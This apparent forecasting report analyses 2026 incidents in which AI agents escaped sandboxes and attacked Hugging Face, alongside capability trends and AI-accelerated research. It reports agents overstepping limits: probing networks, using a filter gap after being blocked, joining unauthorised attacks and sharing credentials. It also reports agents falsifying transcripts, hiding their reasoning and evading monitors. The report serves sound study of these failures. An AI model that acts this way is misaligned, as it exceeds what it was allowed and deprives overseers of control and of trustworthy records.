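The 20 September incident did the least damage of the four but may be the most informative, because OpenAI had recently tightened its controls and monitoring was on. An agent in training was supposed to identify facts about the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it began testing its network access, and a control blocked a direct connection to a public chatbot. The agent then found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send the chatbot a series of questions, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after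 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The published details come from OpenAI's own investigation, and the press accounts mention no harm to anyone outside OpenAI.

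For this work, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run if certain assumptions hold. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second held, detection didn't help much while the agent carried on. Neither of the assumptions OpenAI mentions covers how quickly someone would stop the run.

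### Where the incidents fall among the five events

| Incident | Isolation from the internet | Other controls | Detection and response | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | On; agents got out through unknown flaws | Filters, standing instructions and action review off | Alert on 19 July, 11 days after agents regained access | Strict bypass of one layer |
| Anthropic, from April | Off by mistake | Filters off; safety training in place | Review of old records in July | Overreach |
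| UK institute, July | Off by choice; the sandbox itself held | Filters off; no stated rules on internet use | Alert after three days; runs ended within an hour | Overreach |
| OpenAI, September | On, with a gap | Training already penalised the behaviour | Alert within 15 minutes; automatic shutdown failed | Overreach, close to a strict bypass |

The July case is the hardest to classify. It can be called a strict bypass of isolation because OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the network controls were working, and no person steered the agents out. It would not meet the stricter criterion suggested in the first section, because chain-of-thought monitoring and several other controls were off. Hugging Face also had real defences, but these were its ordinary security, not controls that OpenAI relied on to contain its models.

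None of the four incidents was a jailbreak, because nobody talked a model out of a refusal. None was a loss of control in the narrow sense either, though OpenAI's came closest. On 19 July, its agents had administrator access to a cluster and access to credentials for some of the company's cloud services. OpenAI began disabling the evaluation soon after the alert and reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Regaining control was slow and expensive, but possible. The agents never came close to making decisions on humanity's behalf, so AI takeover remains entirely a forecast.

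### A warning that controls fail in practice

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The best argument for this reading is how people responded to the evidence they had. OpenAI employed a security team, ran monitoring tools and had seen agents reach the internet in May, yet it restarted the evaluation before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Anthropic believed for months that it had closed a connection that was open. AISI admits that it didn't revisit its view of internet access quickly enough as models improved. These organisations specialise in dangerous AI behaviour, and most companies that use agents will probably be less careful.

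The agents' behaviour also supports the warning. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. One agent stopped because it thought the action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Training had evidently given the models an unreliable sense of the limits.

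The four incidents are not the whole record. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). We can't tell from that number alone how serious the activity was or whether it all came from tests.

When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. A drop that large is hard to explain if ordinary controls work as badly as this reading suggests. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, although customers run agents too and would presumably have noticed some attacks of this size.

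A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when many agents share what they learn. As a crude estimate, it would leave seven of 700 attackers. Seven may be too few to organise a campaign like July's, but a single agent found and shared the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI measured the reduction itself, using an evaluation it created after the incident, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

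### A flaw in the evaluations

Anthropic makes the main case for the opposite reading. It considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs the test. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into a system and false information about where they were, and they mostly took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. On this view, the lesson is to check the network before starting a hacking test.

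The design of the tests supports this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board in July. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by leaving the intended scope. Both organisations had unintentionally given persistent hacking agents a reason to look for illegitimate answers.

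Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. This is plausible, since the filters are meant to stop this kind of hacking, but Anthropic has not reported testing it. OpenAI did replay some of July's activity through its review system, and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

Bad test design cannot explain everything the models did. In all four runs that involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model recognised that its target was real but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic's newest model did stop in a comparable situation. The company finds this cautiously encouraging, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. In some of AISI's runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

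Some of the behaviour also began before the tests. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the research model found that agents probed the systems around them more as training went on, and that some had earned rewards for it. A model with that habit will bring it to well-designed tests too, although it may have less reason to act on it when the task is solvable. In September, the agent kept looking for a way out even though the reward signal correctly penalised doing so. A configuration error let it reach the internet, but that doesn't explain why it kept trying after a control had blocked it.

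The evaluation-flaw reading is mostly right about the controls in the Anthropic and UK incidents, and about half right for July, when one real barrier was in place and failed. The failures are still relevant to forecasts in every case, because configuration errors are a normal part of how organisations run computers. Forecasters should count such errors in estimating when AI could defeat ordinary controls, but for the best controls they should give the July incident some weight, the September one a little, and the other two almost none.

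METR has listed questions that an independent inquiry into such incidents should answer, according to a summary by The Decoder. They include whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would reliably remove the cause. OpenAI has published partial answers about its training. METR's six days at the company were not meant to cover the fixes, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the next model will behave better because the cause has been removed.

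### Whether controls are catching up

Detection at OpenAI has improved a great deal, judging by two incidents. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery. In September, it took 15 minutes. The response improved less. Under a rule OpenAI set in August for its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but the September run continued for about five times that long.

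OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour while investigating the attack. In a separate test, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but these too were cases the company already knew about.

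This kind of monitor depends on an accurate record. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its graders and monitors see, so METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Models' reasoning could also become less trustworthy if Mills's unnamed sources are right that some of the most advanced internal models conceal theirs.

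The developers also slowed down. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI shut down the research model and, in August, announced a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest category of hacking risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the new safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. That is a serious burden, and it gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to make exceptions.

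The August pause did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. It restarted frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes moving this work into offline environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had also ordered teams of its own agents to try to break out.

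The agents found unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training. It says that none of the escape routes the agents found was both trivially easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that monitors would detect but nobody would close in time.

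These exercises are good evidence about capability, because the agents were attacking defences that OpenAI had just strengthened. But they are not evidence about propensity, and don't count as a strict bypass, because people had told the agents to escape. They are also limited as a way of checking the environment, because existing models do the testing, while the environment has to hold a model that is still improving and may become better at finding flaws than its testers.

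Outside checks are beginning, but slowly. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

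## Turning measured trends into a date

The 2026 incidents don't show when better controls might fail. To estimate that, forecasters usually measure how fast AI models are improving and extend the trend. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of what the models can do.
2. Work out how fast that measure has been growing.
3. Choose the level at which the controls would fail.
4. Read off the date when the trend reaches that level.

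Researchers have plenty of data for the first two steps and almost none for the third.

### How METR and AISI measure progress

Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes how METR calculates it. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then runs each model about eight times on every task. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task of that length in minutes, because the 16 hours are the time a person would need.

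METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of the best models of the time at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) revised the test in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models were the same, but METR had altered the set of tasks, switched its testing software and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

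AISI, the UK testing institute, applies the same idea to hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the tasks that models complete on their own in a narrow set of cyber tests. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. A tenfold increase takes about 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second, so the new estimate moved the forecast date almost a year earlier. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

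AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with a foothold and must carry out a long intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of 10 attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of 10. These results are harder to plot as a trend, but the tasks more closely resemble what an escaping agent would have to do.

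METR published its most recent results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on a new set of tests. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

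This difference matters more for some of the five events than for others. An agent looking for a gap in a sandbox learns immediately whether a connection worked, much as it does on a coding test. Staying out of human control for months would involve many decisions without such quick feedback. Trends on tasks that a computer can check are therefore better evidence about a strict bypass than about loss of control.

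### The calculation

If the measure keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date follows from one formula:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. In March 2026, METR tested Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose a set of controls would fail against a model with a 160-hour horizon, which is about a month of full-time work. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. At 89 days each, they would take about 295 days, which gives a date of January 2027.

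Help Net Security reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024, which the table rounds to four. The slowest rate in the table, a doubling every 207 days, gives the latest dates and is close to the seven-month pace since 2019. The table also includes a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. It repeats each calculation with the 80% horizon, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

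| Horizon in March 2026 | Threshold | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 160 hours | 3.3 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 160 hours | 5.7 | August 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
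| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 2,000 hours | 9.3 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

Both thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any set of controls fails at either. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. The 50% calculation therefore starts at the limit of what METR could measure reliably, and everything after that is extrapolation. The example uses the March measurement because the November tests contain different tasks. Combining a starting level from the new tests with a growth rate from the old ones would repeat the problem of January's revision, when a change in the tests looked like a change in the models.

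The dates in the table run from January 2027 to mid-2031, although every row starts from the same model in the same month. The method's main attraction is that doubling the threshold delays the date by only one doubling time, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the threshold and still miss the date by only a year or two. But an error in the growth rate affects every doubling, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is higher.

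Ajeya Cotra of METR made a forecast this way. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

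### How uncertain the inputs are

The 12-hour model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's 95% confidence interval for it ran from five to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR stressed how imprecise the measurement was. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, uncertainty about this one model moves the date by almost 15 months.

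The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model found hard. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier test set, counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models. With so few, one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were hacking puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do. That makes the horizon a worse guide to AI abilities in general, but perhaps a better guide to sandbox escapes, which require hacking.

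Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily on longer ones. Going from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

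The dates don't support reading Fithian's result as a sign that recent progress is partly an illusion. According to Lee, the best horizon was four minutes in March 2023, 40 minutes in December 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Most of the first gain falls in the easy range. The second falls entirely outside it, yet the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months. If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, progress has sped up even more than the raw figures show.

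Growth may slow down again. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the companies' spending on computing, because a large part of a budget is much harder to increase tenfold than a small one. Growth could also speed up if AI is accelerating its own development, a possibility examined in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The formula assumes a constant doubling time, so it doesn't account for either change.

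### Succeeding half the time

Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, written in 2025 soon after METR published its time-horizon graph, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects both human time as a measure of difficulty and 50% success as the standard. Few people would rely on software that fails half the time. The choice of standard also greatly affects the result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A forecaster using the 80% figure would therefore have seen almost no progress in that release.

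METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take a large number of nearly flawless tasks, because if one task in 50 is faulty, even a perfect model can't reach 99%. But a rough estimate for Mythos Preview is possible from its two published figures, 80% success on 3.1-hour tasks and 50% on 16-hour tasks. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through those two points, reaches 99% at about four minutes. So the model's horizon could be 16 hours or about four minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed.

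Marcus is right on this point when AI is doing a job, but his objection is weaker when AI is trying to escape its controls. The same curve gives Mythos Preview about a 12% chance of success on a 160-hour task and just under 2% on a 2,000-hour task. These figures are very uncertain because such tasks are far longer than any METR measured. Still, if 20 agents each had an independent 12% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 90%. A high success rate is the right standard only where one failed attempt would rule out further attempts. In other cases, even a date based on the 50% horizon may be too late.

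### Test tasks and real work

METR lists systematic differences between its original tasks and real ones. In the tests, a computer scores every answer, few tasks penalize mistakes, resources are seldom scarce, and the model never has to deal with other agents. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses these differences to argue that the graph shows almost nothing about where AI is heading. METR also reports that scores fall when graders judge a piece of work as a whole.

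Tests that forgive mistakes probably make escape look easier than it is, because an intruder that trips an alarm can lose everything it has gained. Testing an agent without others around could make escape look harder, because July's agents helped one another by sharing credentials. Witkin is right that nobody can read a date for a strict bypass directly from the graph, but he goes too far in dismissing the measure entirely.

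The type of task matters as well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that AI abilities differ greatly between kinds of task, and extends the method to areas such as driving and operating a computer, for which it had less robust data. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported similar differences within a single company, with agents working alone succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

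In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, seven months after METR had measured at least 16 hours on its own tasks. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the real-work horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

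A 33-fold error is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay every date by about 20 months. However, part of the gap is a difference in units, because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might work up to 10 times faster.

Naam also argues that the real-work horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's figures support him only at high success rates. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that modest success rate seems to have more than doubled in seven months, though it remains far shorter than on the tests. Research work is also only a proxy for escape, and finding a software flaw may be closer to METR's tidy tasks than to a researcher's daily work.

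### Choosing the threshold

Nobody has agreed on a horizon at which strict controls would fail, and there may be no single one. A horizon describes how a model performs on a range of tasks, but a sandbox is a particular obstacle. An expert might need an hour to get out of a badly configured sandbox, while a whole team might still be stuck in a good one after a year. The same model could escape from the first but not the second.

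In the July break-in, at least one working layer failed against models including GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had measured in June. The result was about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Those figures are more than four doublings apart, so the incident does little to fix a threshold, even for the layer that failed.

METR has good reason to count cheating as failure when testing whether a model can do a job, but it is less clear that someone forecasting a bypass should too. A model that finds an unintended way to pass a test is using some of the abilities it would need to get around a control. Tests are often easier to fool than security systems, though, so the 270-hour figure is no better as a measure of escape ability.

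Measures tied to a particular control would be more useful. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. This matters for monitoring because a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch only the plans a model has to write down. The study puts Astra's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Even for this measure, nobody knows what horizon a model would need to plan a bypass without writing out its reasoning.

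Defenders also improve, as OpenAI's new offline training environments show, so the threshold rises. If the horizon needed to defeat the controls doubles every 12 months while models' horizons double every four, the gap closes by one doubling every six months, because 1/4 minus 1/12 is 1/6. The 160-hour calculation then gives late 2027 instead of spring 2027. If the controls improved as fast as the models, the models would never reach the threshold. Nobody has measured how fast controls improve on a scale like this, and many companies will be slow to adopt the best ones.

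### Predicting failures from behaviour

A time horizon measures only capability, but loss of control also depends on what a model is inclined to do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a score meant to cover both. The score multiplies three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. These factors cover 13 narrower traits, such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception, which the researchers measure with 29 sets of tests. A model that scores 0.5 on all three factors gets 0.125 overall, but only 0.025 if its evasion score drops to 0.1.

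To test whether the score predicts anything, they ran 13 models through 20 scenarios in contained simulations, with 20 versions of each, or 400 cases per model. In one scenario, an agent that is short of memory on a shared computer can shut down a competing program and present this as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and a monitor missed it. The monitor, an older model called GPT-4.1, read the record after the agent had finished.

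Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57. The score therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation between models but only about a third of the variation between pairs, which makes it more useful for identifying risky models than for predicting which situations will go wrong. With only 13 models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as unrelated when five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

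The most important result for extrapolating a capability trend is that models of similar ability behaved differently. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their capability scores were similar. Two companies could therefore have models that reach the same time horizon in the same month, yet face quite different risks. Most models readily recognised that they were being monitored, and the average score for situational awareness was 0.71. Average scores were much lower for sabotaging controls (0.21) and for hiding abilities (0.18).

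Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the score against simulations, not real losses of control. In at least one scenario, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so it was partly obeying instructions, which would not count as a strict bypass. The agents also had to fool only one fairly weak monitor, so the results don't show how they would perform against isolation, permission limits and live monitoring together.

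The study compares two sets of tests on the same models. Although it calls this approach predictive, it hasn't yet shown that today's scores predict how later models will behave, and it includes none of the models involved in the summer's incidents. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable loss of control. They offer no evidence of how high a score would be enough, so anyone using this measure to predict a date would again have to guess the threshold.

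Forecasters would also have to allow for scores that fall. Retraining one Qwen model to correct its worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which tricks to expect from the retrained model cut the rate further, to 22%. Time horizons have so far mostly risen from one leading model to the next, but a company could release a more capable model that fails less often than its predecessor.

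## Whether AI speeding up AI research brings the date forward

If recursive self-improvement sped up AI progress, dates forecast from a steady trend would be too late. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

Most people who predict an early date expect a feedback loop like this, while many who predict a late one expect it to be weak. Two forecasters can therefore predict very different years even if they agree about what today's models can do and what a model would need to defeat its controls.

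Suppose the controls would fail after six more years of progress at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it stays doubled, they would fail after three years. If the pace starts out doubled and then doubles again every year, they would fail after about 1.6 years. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger amount of progress, and adds a case in which the extra speed halves every year.

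| Progress needed, in years at the old pace | Pace stays doubled | Pace starts doubled, then doubles every year | Pace starts doubled, then the extra speed halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 6 | 3 years | 1.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 24 | 12 years | 3.2 years | 22.6 years |

The three assumptions give dates within about five months of one another if controls would fail after two more years of progress, but almost two decades apart if they would fail after 24. Whether the speed-up compounds therefore matters much more to a forecaster who thinks loss of control is far off than to one who thinks a strict bypass is close.

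The LEAP experts' median year for AGI is 2050, which is also 24 years after 2026. Moving that date to 2030 by the same calculation would be a mistake, because the experts presumably allowed for some speed-up already. The compounding case also requires research to end up running at about 19 times the old pace.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and code, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes their report at length.

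The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

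METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Anthropic would have reached roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power was not one of them.

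Ruling this out makes the speed-up harder to explain. In its pilot study, METR measured progress as "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. A developer that doubles its computing power and also halves the amount its methods need has quadrupled its effective compute. Suppose computing power and better methods had each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have had to improve 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

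METR writes that a large acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, it would probably require remarkable growth in other inputs. This passage appears in a German translation of METR's report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most METR staff on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled, but they still disagree among themselves.

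Anthropic's employees describe a much bigger change. In informal polls, the average estimate from those using the best internal model was that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's speed isn't the company's. Still, the two figures can both be right. If AI made half of the research work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, research overall would go about 1.8 times as fast. METR's May survey of AI use (2026) gives another reason to discount such reports. People take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, even if the tasks were hardly worth doing.

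Counts of output have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and he says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

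### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and say how much they depended on the removed evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument has some merit, because a report that explained how to double the pace of AI research could bring the date forward. It also suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

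thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. METR's own description gives this only partial support. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Someone with the full report might therefore come away less certain than METR's headline figure suggests. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much". On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

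### Other explanations for the doubling

Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated, but thinks much of the acceleration came from catching up with the best models. A company that is behind can learn from what its rivals have already shown to work, but it loses that advantage once it catches up. METR gives an unusually low early growth rate as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration.

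Spending is another possible cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because companies can also spend more on staff and experiments.

The result depends heavily on three unreleased models in METR's data, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its published description of another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. They may, but a few recent models can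 change an estimate considerably, and outsiders can't test the unreleased ones.

### OpenAI's smaller figure

OpenAI published its own study on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measured from late 2024. That is a rise of about 17%, whereas METR found 90% at Anthropic. Mother Jones considers OpenAI's data richer.

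Some of the gap comes from the studies' different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with the company's own past. The 17% comes from comparing OpenAI's models with an industry-wide trend that another organisation measured on a different version of the index. Epoch's period also overlaps with OpenAI's, so any recent acceleration has already raised Epoch's figure of 14.

Epoch AI's period also starts later than METR's, in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch puts growth for non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year. If that was roughly the pace before September 2024, average growth from March 2024 to October 2025 would be about 11.5 points a year. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year would then be a 1.4-fold speed-up, which falls inside METR's wider range. This adjustment is crude and may be too generous, because OpenAI notes that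 its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original.

The indexes probably also contain different tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found no clear explanation for why Anthropic's index and Epoch's diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's most closely, since coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. If he is right, progress may be accelerating most in the skills that could speed up AI research.

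OpenAI's study also found that agents' working time rose 11-fold between May and October, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The pace of progress has changed little despite this extra labour, but the 16.4 figure averages over a period that began nine months before May, and research done in the summer takes time to reach a finished model. The study is therefore better evidence that the loop was weak until mid-2026 than that it will stay weak.

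OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone willing to give up at most 40% of their team values the agents as if they made each remaining person worth about 1.7 people. The question was hypothetical and the respondents like their tools, but 1.7 is much closer to METR's doubling than to the 12-fold claims at Anthropic.

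### Whether the speed-up compounds

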